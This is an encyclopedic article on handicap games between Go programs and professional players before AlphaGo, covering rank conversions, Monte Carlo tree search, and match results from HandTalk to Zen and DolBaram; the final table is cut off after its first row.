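# Handicap games between Go programs and professional players before AlphaGo

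## What a handicap game measures, and where programs stood before 2008

Computer Go is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that play the board game Go. From 2008 to 2015 the best programs were far too weak to play professionals evenly, so they played handicap games, in which the program began with extra stones on the board. The handicap a program needed to win fell from nine stones in August 2008 to four in March 2012. It stayed at four for every program except AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, which beat the professional Fan Hui in October 2015 and the world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 without a handicap. The earlier games are still of interest because they measured the gap between programs and strong human players in stones, a unit Go players had long used among themselves.

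### The game and its ranks

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a board of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move once placed, but a player captures enemy stones by completely surrounding them. Each side tries to wall off more of the board than the other, and when neither can gain any more, both pass and count. Black has the advantage of playing first, so in an even game, the kind played between equals, White receives compensating points called komi. Komi is usually 7½ points under Chinese rules and 6½ under Japanese rules, and the half point prevents draws.

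When one player is clearly stronger, the weaker player takes Black and has two or more handicap stones on the board before White's first move, and White gets little or no komi. The customary maximum is nine stones, one on each marked point. Larger handicaps make for a strange game because Black is too weak to follow much of what White is doing.

Amateur ranks are also based on handicap stones, with one rank worth roughly one stone. Beginners start at about 30 kyu and count down to 1 kyu as they improve, and the next ranks run from 1 dan up to 7 dan. A 3-kyu player therefore gives a 7-kyu player four stones. Professionals have a separate, higher scale from 1 dan to 9 dan, usually written 1p to 9p. They earn promotion mostly through tournament results, and the steps between their ranks are much smaller than a stone.

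### From results to ranks

The fair handicap between two players is the number of stones at which each would win about half the games, and it measures how far apart they are in strength. Even games could not have measured this gap between a 2008 program and a 9p. The program would have lost all twenty games of an even match, and so would a program five ranks weaker, leaving no difference in their scores. Results become informative when the program receives enough stones that the professional starts to lose some games.

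A single game does not establish the fair handicap between two players, at which each would win half the games. A program that wins once with nine stones is probably not much more than nine stones weaker than its opponent, but six stones might have been enough, and the win may have been luck. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) gives an idea of how much luck there is. It reports a test in which one program gave stones to a weaker one. The stronger program won 74% of games at one stone, 50% at two, 30.4% at three and 10.8% at four, so the fair handicap was two stones. At one stone the weaker program still won about a quarter of the games, and anyone who saw only one of those wins would have thought it stronger than it was.

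In those figures, each extra stone near the fair handicap moved the win rate by about 22 percentage points. If games between people and programs behave similarly, reducing the typical error due to chance to half a stone would take about twenty games at one handicap. After three games, the error would still be more than a stone. Most of the public matches against professionals had one, two or three games.

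The opponents also differed in rank, which makes the raw handicaps hard to compare. Nick Wedd, who kept the main public list of games between people and Go programs, put them all on one scale, using a conversion set out in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. One amateur rank equals one stone. One professional rank equals a third of a stone, with 1p level with an amateur 6⅓ dan and 9p therefore level with 9 dan. A handicap of n stones is worth n − ½. The half comes off because Black would have had the first move anyway: one "handicap stone" is just the right to start without paying komi, and that puts Black half a move ahead of an even game, not a whole one. So:

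level of an equal opponent = rank of the human player − (n − ½)

Here 1 dan counts as 1, 1 kyu as 0, 2 kyu as −1, and so on down.

Wedd's example comes from November 1997, when three Taiwanese inseis (trainee professionals) each gave 11 stones to HandTalk, the leading program of the day. Wedd rates the inseis as amateur 6-dans. Eleven stones are worth 10½ ranks, and 6 − 10½ = −4½, which is halfway between 5 kyu and 6 kyu; Wedd calls it 6 kyu. A player of about that rank would have had an even chance in those games. HandTalk won two of the three. Wedd treats each win as mild evidence that the program was no weaker than 7 kyu, and the loss as mild evidence that it was no stronger than 5 kyu, but he does not conclude that it was 6 kyu. Narrowing the range takes many such games.

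### The Ing prizes and the programs of the 1990s

HandTalk played the inseis for prize money from the Ing Foundation of Taiwan, which sponsored a yearly computer Go tournament from 1985 to 2000. The winning program could then challenge human players for a further prize. Each prize had a set handicap, and once a program had won it, the next challenger received fewer stones. The 1998 rules, reproduced at computer-go.info, set best-of-three matches against players under 16 for all but the last two prizes, where the opponents would be professionals. The young players were typically amateur 5- or 6-dans aged about twelve, according to Smart Games, the website of Many Faces of Go's author, David Fotland. The results below follow Wedd's list at computer-go.info.

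| Handicap stones | Prize (Taiwanese dollars) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100,000 | Goliath won it in 1991 |
| 15 | 150,000 | HandTalk won it in 1995 |
| 13 | 200,000 | HandTalk won it in 1995 |
| 11 | 250,000 | HandTalk lost 0–3 in 1996 and won 2–1 in 1997 |
| 9 | 400,000 | Three programs tried, from 1998 to 2000, and lost all nine games |
| 8, and on down to an even game | 550,000, rising to 40,000,000 | No program got this far |

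Handicap games were not always played under controlled conditions. In 1995 the opponents were youth champions aged nine or ten, who had a few minutes to practise against HandTalk beforehand. According to Fotland's report on computer-go.info, HandTalk was doing very well at 15 stones when, around move 100, a reporter stepped on the main power cord and shut down every computer in the room. All three games restarted from the first move. HandTalk won two of them, then won two of three at 13 stones.

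The prize for an even match was worth more than a million US dollars. In October 1998, computer-go.info's *1998 Ing Computer Goe Cup* put programs at least ten years away from the strength needed to win it. The foundation's offer expired in 2000, when programs still had not advanced past nine-stone games against teenagers.

Other games from the same years suggest that the programs were much weaker. In July 1997, four months before its success at 11 stones, HandTalk lost an exhibition game at an artificial intelligence conference to Janice Kim, a 1p, who gave it 25 stones. The game record is lost, but Müller's *Computer Go Game Records* cites a report that the margin was "only a few points". Wedd's formula rates a program that needs 25 stones against a 1p at about 19 kyu, not far above a beginner. The inseis' games point to about 6 kyu, and HandTalk could hardly have gained thirteen ranks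 between July and November.

Part of the trouble is that the formula assumes a stone is worth the same at every level of play. That is doubtful when Black starts with 25 stones, and Wedd leaves games with 18 or more out of his graph. The rest of the trouble is how the programs of the time handled a lead. In August 1998, a few months before it won the Ing tournament, Many Faces of Go took 29 stones against Martin Müller, an amateur 6-dan who wrote his own Go program, and lost by six points. Müller (2001), in *Two Representative Computer Go Games*, judged most of the program's moves quite reasonable. He thought its main fault was fighting a stronger opponent on even terms, when slow and very safe moves would have preserved some of its huge initial advantage.

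Jean-loup Gailly's games pose the biggest problem for inferring a program's strength from a handicap. Gailly was an amateur 5-kyu, ten ranks below the inseis and, judging by their games, about HandTalk's equal. In July 1998 he gave HandTalk 17 stones and beat it, according to Wedd's table. The table's introduction gives the handicap as 20 stones, but the table lists that figure for Gailly's win over a different program, Go++. Müller's collection has three more of his wins, at 12, 13 and 14 stones, the last by 117 points. The formula would place HandTalk at 21 or 22 kyu based on the 17-stone game.

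Gailly played the commercial version, which may have been weaker than the one that competed for the Ing prizes. Wedd thinks it more important that Gailly had spent many games learning HandTalk's mistakes and how to exploit them, and estimates that this kind of study can improve a player's results by nine stones or more. It worked on the older programs because they tended to repeat a mistake whenever the same position came up. A fair handicap therefore depends on the opponent as well as the program. The inseis' games are probably the better guide to HandTalk's strength against someone who hadn't studied it as Gailly had.

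Progress after that was slow. Wu and colleagues put programs in general below 6 kyu as late as 2006, no better than the level HandTalk had seemed to reach against the inseis nine years earlier.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, the method that ended the standstill, appeared in 2006. Earlier programs judged positions using hand-written Go knowledge, and nobody had managed to write down enough of it. Monte Carlo tree search instead plays many quick simulated games from the current position and counts the wins that follow each move. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) divides each round of the search into four steps.

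1. Select. Starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising moves through the tree of positions it has already examined, until it reaches one with an untried move.
2. Expand. It adds the position after that move to the tree.
3. Play out. From there it plays a whole game to the end at great speed, choosing moves at random or with a few simple rules. One such simulated game is a playout.
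4. Update. It goes back up the path it took, adding one visit to every position on it and, where the playout was a win, one win.

The program repeats this until its time runs out, and then plays the move with the most visits.

Most of the cleverness is in the first step. If the program always followed the move with the best record so far, one unlucky playout could bury a good move for ever. If it spread its visits evenly, it would waste most of them on bad moves. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the best-known compromise in 2006, a rule called UCT, which picks the move with the highest value of

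w/v + C × √(ln N / v)

where w is the number of wins recorded for the move, v the number of visits to it, N the number of visits to the position it starts from, and C a constant that the programmer sets. The first term favours moves that have done well and the second favours moves that the program has hardly tried. Take C = 1 and a position with 100 visits. Move A has won 48 of 80 playouts and scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84. Move B has won only 9 of 20 but scores 0.45 + 0.48 = 0.93, so B gets the next playout. If B keeps losing, its score soon drops below A's and the search returns to A.

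This made extra processors useful again. Chess programs had always used faster machines to search deeper, but according to Wedd, more computing power did little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006. Playouts are nearly independent, so a hundred processors can run them side by side and pool the counts. The gain is less than a hundredfold because the processors must either spend time exchanging results or search without some of the others' results. It was still large enough that Go programmers looked for supercomputers, and MoGo was running on one when, with a nine-stone handicap, it beat a professional in August 2008.

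The method also changed how programs played when ahead. A playout counts as a win or a loss, whatever the score, so the search chooses a move that wins by half a point in 80% of playouts over one that wins by thirty points in 70%. This mostly helps in a handicap game, where Black starts far ahead and only has to keep the lead. It is more or less the safe play that Müller had found missing in Many Faces of Go, and he later wrote in an e-mail that the new method "automatically" took care of some of the old programs' exploitable behaviour. A program's winning margin is also a poor guide to its strength, because the search does not maximize the margin.

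When a program wins nearly every playout, good and bad moves score about the same, so it can play weak moves and let its lead shrink until the game is close. A program that is far behind has the same problem because it loses nearly every playout. Programmers responded with dynamic komi, which Wu and colleagues describe as widely used. The search uses a komi different from the game's actual one, chosen so that the program wins about half its playouts and the scores again separate good moves from bad.

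It also became harder, though not impossible, to prepare as Gailly had. Because the playouts are partly random, a player who has seen a program blunder in a position cannot count on the same blunder again. Wedd considers his warning about studied weaknesses rather less relevant to games from 2008 onwards.

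## From nine stones to six, 2008 and 2009

Catalin Taranu, a Romanian 5p, gave MoGo nine stones at the Paris Go Tournament on 23 March 2008 and won. The loss is weak evidence about MoGo at full strength because, according to computer-go.info, the program played part of the game on a 256-core system and the rest on only four cores. The day before, the two had played three even games on a 9×9 board. MoGo won only the game in which the 256-core system worked.

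### Portland, 7 August 2008

MoGo next received a nine-stone handicap against Myungwan Kim, an 8-dan professional, at the US Go Congress in Portland, Oregon. MoGo won the one-hour game, billed as "Humanity's Last Stand?", by 1.5 points while more than 500 people watched on the Go server KGS.

Few had expected the computer to win. David Doshay, the programmer who had suggested the match, said he was "shocked at the result" (Garlock, *Computer Beats Pro at U.S. Go Congress*, 2008). Bob Hearn, a Dartmouth College computer scientist who was in the audience, wrote that people had assumed the computer would be "slaughtered, as usual" (Boylston Chess Club, *Computer beats pro at US Go Congress*, 2008).

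Kim had also played three quick games against MoGo. He won easily at nine stones and again at 11, then lost at 12 by 3.5 points in a game with 15 minutes on the clock. Garlock's report does not make clear when these games were played, but a joint press release from Maastricht University, NCF, NWO and SARA (2008) dates them to 5 August, two days before the main game. MoGo lost a fast game with 11 stones but won the main game with nine, when it had an hour. More time allows more playouts, which probably accounts for some of the difference, but four games are too few to show how much.

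Accounts of MoGo's hardware differ, but it almost certainly used 800 cores. Wedd's list gives 800 nodes with four cores each, or 3,200 cores. The Mogo Team wrote the day after the game that it had used 25 nodes of Huygens, a Dutch supercomputer in Amsterdam, each with 16 dual-core processors, or 800 cores in total. The whole machine had 104 nodes and 3,328 cores, so 3,200 would have been nearly all of it. A poster by Audibert, Chaslot and colleagues, in *Supercomputer beats Go pro*, also gives MoGo's share as 10 to 25 nodes.

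Each node built two search trees and sent them to the other nodes every 350 milliseconds. Huygens had been upgraded only on 1 August, and the team described getting MoGo to run on it in time as "a lot of hard work and stress".

Kim told Garlock that MoGo "played really well". It took an early lead in the lower right-hand corner, where Kim made a mistake and MoGo found what Kim called "some 5-dan moves". After that, every time Kim played aggressively, MoGo answered safely, even if that meant giving up some stones. Kim said it "just played the most sure way to win". This is expected of Monte Carlo tree search, and the 1.5-point margin does not mean that the game was close.

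### How strong was MoGo?

Kim put MoGo at "two or maybe three dan". Wedd's formula gives a lower rank of about 1 kyu, since it counts an 8-dan professional as 8⅔ and subtracts 8½ for the nine stones, leaving ⅙. The two estimates are compatible, because a win suggests only that the program was no weaker than the level the formula gives. Kim saw "no chance" of beating MoGo at nine stones and thought even eight would be difficult.

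The next results are harder to reconcile with a strength of 2 or 3 dan, for which the formula gives a fair handicap against Kim of about seven or six stones. On 21 September, at the Cotsen Open, Kim gave MoGo seven stones twice and won both games. MoGo threw away the first, a 15-minute game, by spending moves 39 to 73 chasing stones in a ladder, a zigzag pursuit across the board that works only if the fleeing stones never gain an extra liberty (an adjacent empty point). These stones already had one, so the ladder could not work. The second game allowed 90 minutes each, so lack of time does not explain that loss.

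Games against amateurs in Taiwan that same month agree better with Kim's estimate. Olivier Teytaud, one of MoGo's programmers, reported that it usually beat 6-dans with five stones, lost to them with four, and beat a 5-dan with four. By the formula, these results put MoGo at roughly 2 dan. It ran on 16 to 480 cores in those games, fewer than in Portland.

One possible explanation is that handicap games are a poor setting for the method. Lee, Wang and colleagues studied the Taiwanese games in *The Computational Intelligence of MoGo Revealed in Taiwan's Computer Go Tournaments* (2009). They rated MoGo at 3 dan but listed "favorable situations such as handicap games" among its weaknesses, which fits the trouble Monte Carlo programs have with big leads. If so, the number of stones MoGo needed understates its strength in even games. The same applies, less strongly, to its games against amateurs,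 who gave fewer stones.

Hearn compared the Portland game with HandTalk's 25-stone loss to Janice Kim in 1997, which makes the advance look enormous. HandTalk's games against the inseis are a better baseline, and they suggest it played at 6 kyu. MoGo was five ranks stronger than that by the formula's figure for the Portland win, and seven or eight by Kim's estimate. That is still a large improvement, given that most of it came after 2006.

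### Eight stones, then seven, then six

MoGo's record lasted four weeks. On 4 September 2008, Crazy Stone, written by Rémi Coulom, beat Kaori Aoba, a 4-dan professional, with an eight-stone handicap at a conference in Japan. Chaslot, Hoock and colleagues (2008), several of whom worked on MoGo, call it a new record. Crazy Stone beat Aoba again on 14 December with seven stones, after winning the UEC Cup, a computer Go tournament near Tokyo.

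Crazy Stone ran on eight cores both times, a hundredth of what MoGo had in Portland. Aoba's rank was lower than Kim's, but the formula corrects for that. It gives nearly the same level for Crazy Stone's eight-stone win as for MoGo's nine-stone win, and a slightly higher one for Crazy Stone's seven-stone win. *Computer Defeats Pro At 7 Stones* (American Go E-Journal, 2008) quotes Darren Cook, who thought the December game would make Crazy Stone "4 or 5 dan, by Japanese standards", but perhaps only 2 or 3 dan in Europe. Amateur ranks differ between countries by as much as the programs were gaining in a year, so a dan estimate that doesn't name a country is rather vague.

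MoGo returned to Taiwan in February 2009, now running on 640 cores of Huygens, and played three professionals on the full board. At seven stones, it won one of four games against Chou Chun-Hsun, a 9p who had won the LG Cup, a major international tournament, in 2007. It lost both its games at seven stones to Shih Chin, a 2p. At six stones, it won one of two games against Li-Chen Chien, a 1p.

Wedd notes that whenever both sides won at least one game at this event, the human lost the first and won all the rest. Wedd suggests that the players learned from the first game or from talking to one another. Chou had already beaten MoGo at seven stones in September 2008, and said the win was clear by move 30. Even so, Chou lost the first game in February and then won three in a row. It seems that a professional could adjust to MoGo after one game, whereas Gailly had needed many to learn how to beat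 HandTalk.

These are all the wins that programs had against professionals on the full board in 2008 and 2009, with the level that the formula gives for each:

| Date | Program | Professional | Stones | Program's score in the match | Level by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim 8p | 9 | 1 of 1 | 1 kyu |
| 4 September 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba 4p | 8 | 1 of 1 | 1 kyu |
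| 14 December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba 4p | 7 | 1 of 1 | 1 dan |
| February 2009 | MoGo | Chou Chun-Hsun 9p | 7 | 1 of 4 | between 2 and 3 dan |
| February 2009 | MoGo | Li-Chen Chien 1p | 6 | 1 of 2 | 1 dan |
| 14 February 2009 | Many Faces of Go | James Kerwin 1p | 7 | 1 of 1 | 1 kyu |

The six-stone game is the best result by number of stones alone. When the opponent's rank is also considered, MoGo's win over Chou was more impressive by well over a rank, though Chou won the other three games.

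### The Kerwin game and the scoring rule

By this time, Many Faces of Go had switched to Monte Carlo tree search. It played James Kerwin at a press briefing during the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), running on a 32-core cluster supplied by Microsoft. Hearn (2009) reported that the program won by 4.5 points, and warned that the game record on KGS would show a different result.

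The discrepancy comes from the handicap stones. Chinese rules count a player's stones on the board as well as the points they surround, so each surviving handicap stone is worth a point to Black. KGS follows the usual practice of giving White one point per handicap stone in return. Many Faces of Go played without that compensation. Adding seven points to White's score turns Kerwin's 4.5-point loss into a 2.5-point win.

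On paper, the compensation would have reversed the result, but Kerwin might not have won under the other rule. The program aimed only to finish ahead under the count in use. With a target seven points higher, it would have played some moves differently, and Kerwin might have too. Still, Kerwin gave a slightly larger handicap than the figure suggests. Seven points is about the size of komi, which Wedd's formula counts as half a stone, so the real handicap was closer to 7½ stones.

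### The headlines and the seven-stone record

Some reports of the Portland game gave more prominence to the result than to the handicap. GameSpot's *Pro go player beaten by AI* described "an even more alarming milestone" than Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess, and only then mentioned the nine stones. Kevin Kelly reported the handicap and the two quick games that Kim won on his blog, The Technium (2008), but still concluded that "Go has been Turing'd", meaning that computers could now do it. Nine stones in Go are very roughly equivalent to a chess master starting without a queen.

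The press release from Maastricht University and its partners also stated the handicap, but called the game "the first victory of a computer playing Go against a human being". HandTalk had already beaten people for prize money in 1995. The game was not the first win against a professional either, since MoGo had already beaten Taranu on the 9×9 board, and Guo Juan, also a 5p, in a 9×9 blitz game in 2007.

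The announcement from Taiwan was more misleading. ScienceBlog's *French software and Dutch national Supercomputer Huygens establish a new world record* (2009) reported that Huygens had "defeated two human Go professionals in an official match" and set two world records, at seven stones and at six. It did not mention that MoGo lost six of its eight handicap games against professionals that week, three to Chou, two to Shih Chin and one to Chien.

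In Wedd's list, programs won three of the 16 completed seven-stone games they played against professionals on the full board in 2008 and 2009. This count includes Kim's 15-minute game and an extra game that MoGo played against Chou in August 2009, but not an unfinished test game between Kim and Many Faces of Go. Without the 15-minute game and the extra one, the count would be three of 14.

Programs won two of four games against players ranked 1p to 4p, but only one of 12 against 8p and 9p players. Chou played eight of those 12 games.

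A win rate of one in 12 suggests that seven stones were well short of a fair handicap against the strongest professionals. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the disadvantaged side won about 11% of games when the handicap was two stones away from fair. If the same held here, the fair handicap would have been about nine stones, and the formula would put the programs between 1 kyu and 1 dan. This estimate could easily be off by a stone or more, because it rests on only 12 games, which mix several programs and were mostly played against one person. Still, the games give no evidence that programs could generally play professionals evenly at seven stones, let alone six.

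In August 2009, on Jeju Island in South Korea, Chou gave seven stones to Many Faces of Go, Zen and MoGo in turn and beat them all. Rimmel, Teytaud and colleagues reviewed the games with expert players in *Current Frontiers in Computer Go* (2010) and found much the same pattern in each. The programs tried to wall off a large area in the middle of the board and neglected the corners, where territory is easiest to secure. Chou took most of the corners and then invaded the middle. Many Faces of Go lost all four corners. Zen had a good position at move 65 but lost it by failing to defend the corners.

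Rimmel and colleagues also found that the programs misjudged semeais, races in which two groups each need to capture the other to survive. The result of a semeai often depends on a long sequence of exact moves. The search tree may not reach the end of the sequence, and in the playouts, which are partly random, each side may win about half the time even when one is certain to win with correct play. MoGo lost a race like this to Chou and did not detect the loss until the race was almost over. Running more playouts does not help, because they repeat the same error. The researchers had no good general solution and concluded that beating a top professional with seven stones was "still almost impossible".

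The same programs did much better on the 9×9 board. Fuego, a Canadian program, beat Chou in an even 9×9 game during the Jeju event, the first such win over a 9-dan professional. A search gets much closer to the end of a game on a board with 81 points than on one with 361.

Other professionals also won on the full board in the second half of 2009. Kim beat Many Faces of Go at seven stones, and O Meien, a 9p, beat Zen. In November Aoba beat Zen at six stones. The audience was sure that Zen would win until it lost a ko, a fight in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone. A 9p and an 8p each won a six-stone game as well. By the end of 2009, programs had won one of five games at six stones, which was MoGo's first game against Chien in February.

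### Hearn's 32 years

Just after the Portland game, Hearn did what he called a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" of when a computer would play as well as Kim. He reposted it in February 2009, shortly before speaking at the AAAS meeting, and asked for better estimates. The calculation starts from a remark by one of MoGo's programmers that MoGo with twice the computation beat the ordinary version in 63% of games, and that further doublings had so far given the same gain.

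1. A win rate of 63% is worth about half a stone.
2. A full stone therefore takes two doublings, or four times the computation.
3. At the rate computers were then improving, that takes about four years.
4. Kim thought a game at eight stones would be hard, so the gap is about eight stones, and 8 × 4 = 32 years.

That pointed to 2040, on a supercomputer 65,536 (4⁸) times as powerful as MoGo's share of Huygens. The conversion in the first step looks sound and agrees with the test by Wu and colleagues.

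Hearn knew that the later steps were less certain. He optimistically assumed that each doubling would keep bringing the same gain, but the 63% came from MoGo playing a weaker copy of itself, and extra computation might help less against other opponents. He also assumed that Monte Carlo methods would not improve at all, which was pessimistic. He guessed that better algorithms might take a decade off, which still left more than 20 years, when 10 seemed "intuitively reasonable".

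Figures from *Computer are strong?!*, a thread on a Go forum, bear on the optimistic assumption. One player listed MoGo's ratings at thinking times from 6.5 seconds to seven minutes a move. The first three doublings of time added an average of 96 rating points each, and the next three added 67 each. The player took the early gains to be about a stone per doubling, twice Hearn's figure. If these are Elo points, the early gains match the 63% win rate that MoGo's programmer had reported, which is worth 92 points. The player and Hearn then disagree only about how many points make a stone. Either way, the gains were shrinking, so 32 years would be too short if only hardware changed.

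A reply on the mailing list in August 2008 argued that the answer was closer to ten years. Computing power might double every 18 months instead of every two years, which alone would cut 32 years to 24. Much larger machines than Huygens also existed. The MoGo team had nearly obtained 3,000 cores for the match, and the biggest supercomputers had as many as 128,000 processors, 160 times MoGo's 800. The increase would be worth about 3⅔ stones on Hearn's scale if MoGo could have used all the processors efficiently. The remaining 4⅓ stones, at three years each, would take 13 years. Better algorithms would have to make up the difference, and the reply predicted considerable improvements from them because MoGo was probably far from the best possible program.

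Crazy Stone's results made that last point more plausible than it may have looked in August. On Hearn's scale, having a hundredth of the cores should have made it more than three stones weaker than MoGo, yet it beat professionals at handicaps that imply about the same strength. Single wins cannot establish that the two programs were equal, and the cores were not identical. Still, differences in software already seem to have been worth several stones, or more than a decade of hardware improvement at Hearn's rate. Another reply, in February 2009, estimated that programs would take 20 years to reach professional level. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui a little over seven years after the game in Portland.

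## From six stones to four, and the Densei-sen matches, 2010 to 2015

Programs were still losing to Chou Chun-Hsun at seven stones in July 2010, when Chou won two such games at a conference in Barcelona. At the same event, Zen beat Ping-Chiang Chou, a 4p, with six stones. No program had won with so few since MoGo in February 2009. Zen was the work of the programmer Yoji Ojima, and by March 2012 it had brought the handicap down to four. These are its wins against professionals on the full board up to then, as computer-go.info lists them:

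| Date | Professional | Stones | Level by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | Ping-Chiang Chou 4p | 6 | 2 dan |
| 28 November 2010 | Kaori Aoba 4p | 6 | 2 dan |
| 3 August 2011 | Kozo Hayashi 6p | 5 | between 3 and 4 dan |
| December 2011 | Meiko Tei 9p | 6 | between 3 and 4 dan |
| 17 March 2012 | Masaki Takemiya 9p | 5 | between 4 and 5 dan |
| 17 March 2012 | Masaki Takemiya 9p | 4 | between 5 and 6 dan |

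Zen's wins over Hayashi and Tei imply the same playing strength, because Tei's higher rank makes up for the extra stone. Before losing to Zen at six stones, Tei had beaten KCC Igo and Fuego, the winners of the two previous UEC Cups, at the same handicap.

Zen probably improved by less than the three and a half ranks in twenty months that the last column implies. The levels are only rough lower limits, so Zen may already have been better than 2 dan in 2010. On KGS, its best account rose from 5 dan to 6 dan between June 2011 and March 2012.

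Other programs were well behind Zen. Excluding one event in Taipei, programs played nine six-stone games against individual professionals in 2010 and 2011. Zen won three and the professionals won the other six. Rina Fujisawa, a 12-year-old 1p, won one of those six against Erica, and reported that the program played an odd move in the middle game "and blew up". In Taipei, four programs including Zen won two of eight games, but the list gives only their combined score.

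### Takemiya against Zen

Zen played Takemiya at the University of Electro-Communications, the home of the UEC Cup. It won by 11 points with five handicap stones and then by 20 points with four, according to the Nihon Ki-in (2012), Japan's main professional Go association.

The university's records are inconsistent about the second game. *「第8回UEC杯コンピュータ囲碁大会」企画書* (2014), the University of Electro-Communications' plan for a later event, gives five stones for both games and margins of 10 and 19 points. Five is almost certainly a mistake for the second game. According to *Takemiya versus Zen19 on March 17*, a forum post from before the event, the second handicap would go up or down by one stone depending on the first result. Zen won the first game, so it should have received four stones in the second.

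The sources also disagree about the time limits. Wedd's list gives three hours a player, but two games of that length could not have fitted into one afternoon. American Go E-Journal's *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (2012) gives 30 minutes and then 60 seconds a move, which matches the announcement.

Zen ran on four linked PCs with 26 cores between them, about a thirtieth as many as MoGo had used in Portland. If the cores were equally fast, this should have made Zen about two and a half stones weaker than MoGo on Hearn's scale. Instead, Zen won with five fewer stones than MoGo had received, against a higher-ranked opponent. Hearn had calculated that faster hardware alone would add one stone of strength every four years, but the winning handicap had fallen by five stones in three years and seven months.

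O Meien, a 9p who commented on the games, thought Zen might be at the level of a strong amateur 6-dan in Japan. According to the E-Journal's report, adapted from one by David Ormerod, Zen had won partly by avoiding fights and relying on its good judgement of the whole board. With fewer handicap stones it would have to take more risks, and Ormerod wondered whether programs would keep improving steadily under those conditions.

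### The Densei-sen

In June 2012 the university and the Nihon Ki-in agreed to hold games like these every year. In the Densei-sen, the winner and the runner-up of that year's UEC Cup each played one game against a professional chosen by the Nihon Ki-in. The games took place a few days after the cup, under Japanese rules, with 30 minutes a player and then 30 seconds a move. The organisers set the handicaps after seeing the cup results. In 2015 they paid the professional 300,000 yen to play, and offered prizes of 200,000 yen for winning the cup winner's game and 100,000 yen for winning the runner-up's game.

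The organisers' plan describes the event as a regular measurement of how programs progressed from year to year. Two games a year could measure this only very roughly, and the professional changed each time.

Yoshio Ishida was the first professional to play in the Densei-sen, on 20 March 2013. He was 64 and had held the Honinbo, one of the main Japanese titles. His accurate counting and endgame play had earned him the nickname "the Computer". Zen and Crazy Stone each played him with a four-stone handicap. Zen lost by resignation, and Crazy Stone won.

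American Go E-Journal's *Crazy Stone” Computer Go Program Defeats Ishida at Japanese UEC Cup* (2013) gives Crazy Stone's margin as 2.5 points, Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2013* (2013) gives 3, and a newspaper report that Cook (2013) translated for the computer Go mailing list gives 3.5. A three-point lead on the board would explain all three figures. White usually receives half a point of komi in a handicap game, which would reduce the margin to 2.5, and someone probably added the half point instead of subtracting it to get 3.5. *Densei matches*, a page that collects the game records, also gives 2.5.

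Rémi Coulom, Crazy Stone's author, operated the program and discussed the game in a forum thread, *Crazystone with H4 beats Ishida* (tchan001, 2013). Crazy Stone used 25 seconds per move, which left Coulom five seconds to enter it. Its estimated chance of winning fell slightly when Ishida invaded at the top of the board. Another player in the thread reported that Shinji Takao (9p) thought Black was safely ahead from the early fighting at the bottom until the end.

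Ishida said afterwards that the program had the strength of an amateur 6-dan and was perhaps "a genius". The opening had been almost perfect. Cook could not tell whether Ishida meant the rank for Zen as well, but the Nihon Ki-in's account applies it to Crazy Stone alone. Wedd's formula gives 9 − 3½ = 5½ dan for a four-stone win over a 9-dan professional, which looks very close to Ishida's estimate.

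Ishida's and Wedd's estimates are further apart than they look, because Ishida meant 6 dan in Japan, whereas Wedd's scale follows European ranks. Ishida's 6 dan would be about 4 dan in Europe, according to Darren Cook's 2008 comparison. The formula may also overestimate Crazy Stone's strength, since it counts every 9p as 9 dan and professionals keep their rank as they age. Ishida had last won the Honinbo title in 1975. If he had lost a stone in strength since then, the formula would put Crazy Stone at 4½ dan.

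Norimoto Yoda, also a 9p, played the same two programs on 21 March 2014, again at four stones, and also won one game and lost one. Crazy Stone won by 2.5 points after holding a more comfortable lead. According to Müller (2014), it was ten points ahead on the board after move 203, with only three small endgame moves left. It then gave away seven points by playing inside its own territory, and the half point of komi reduced the remaining three to 2.5.

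Such moves lose no points under Chinese rules, but Japanese rules do not count the stones on the board, so each wasted move loses a point. Crazy Stone was far enough ahead to win anyway, and its search ignored the margin. Before those moves it led by 9½ points after komi, or about two-thirds of a stone if seven points are worth half a stone, as in Wedd's treatment of komi.

Zen nearly won its game too. Müller, who was in the audience, wrote on the blog *Martin's Computer Go Adventures* that Zen was a few points ahead before it made several mistakes in the endgame. It resigned a game it would have lost by about 1.5 points.

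### Three stones, and DolBaram

The organisers tried a smaller handicap on 17 March 2015. Cho Chikun, a 9-dan professional who had reached the finals of two Japanese tournaments in March 2012, gave four stones to the cup's runner-up and three to its winner. The runner-up, Lim Jaebum's Korean program DolBaram, won by resignation. Cho won the three-stone game by resignation after 185 moves. It was the first full-board game on Wedd's list in which a professional gave a program only three stones.

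Cho's three-stone opponent was Crazy Stone. *The Power Report* (Power, 2015) names Zen, but also records that Zen lost in the cup's quarterfinals and Crazy Stone won the final. The organisers had planned for Cho to play the winner and the runner-up, and a forum post from the next day, *Cho Chihoon vs Computer Go* (2015), also names Crazy Stone.

Crazy Stone's loss to a 9p with three stones shows only that it was probably no stronger than 6½ dan, and nobody had thought it was. A more informative game took place that year at a conference in Hakodate, where Miori Shimosaka, a 2p, gave Zen three stones and won. Under the formula, that result is mild evidence that Zen was no stronger than about 4 dan.

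DolBaram played again on 14 November 2015, against Lian Xiao, a 7p. The handicap went up by one stone after each game the program lost and down by one after each game it won. Wedd's list gives the handicaps as four, five and six stones and the score as 2–1 to Lian, but doesn't show who won each game. Lian must have won at four stones and then at five before DolBaram won at six. If the match had started at six, DolBaram would have needed two wins to reach four, and a three-game match starting at five could not have included both four and six.

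By the formula, the loss at five stones suggests DolBaram was no stronger than about 4 dan, while its win over Cho suggests it was no weaker than 5½. Either one result was lucky or the formula is inaccurate for one of the professionals. The match with Lian was better designed, because a handicap that changes with the results soon settles near the fair one, but three games were too few for that to happen.

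### The record at four stones

Zen and Crazy Stone played enough games at four stones for a rough estimate of their fair handicap. The table shows every four-stone game on Wedd's list that either program played against a professional from March 2012 to the end of 2015.

| Date | Program | Professional | Programs' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya 9p | 1 of 1 |
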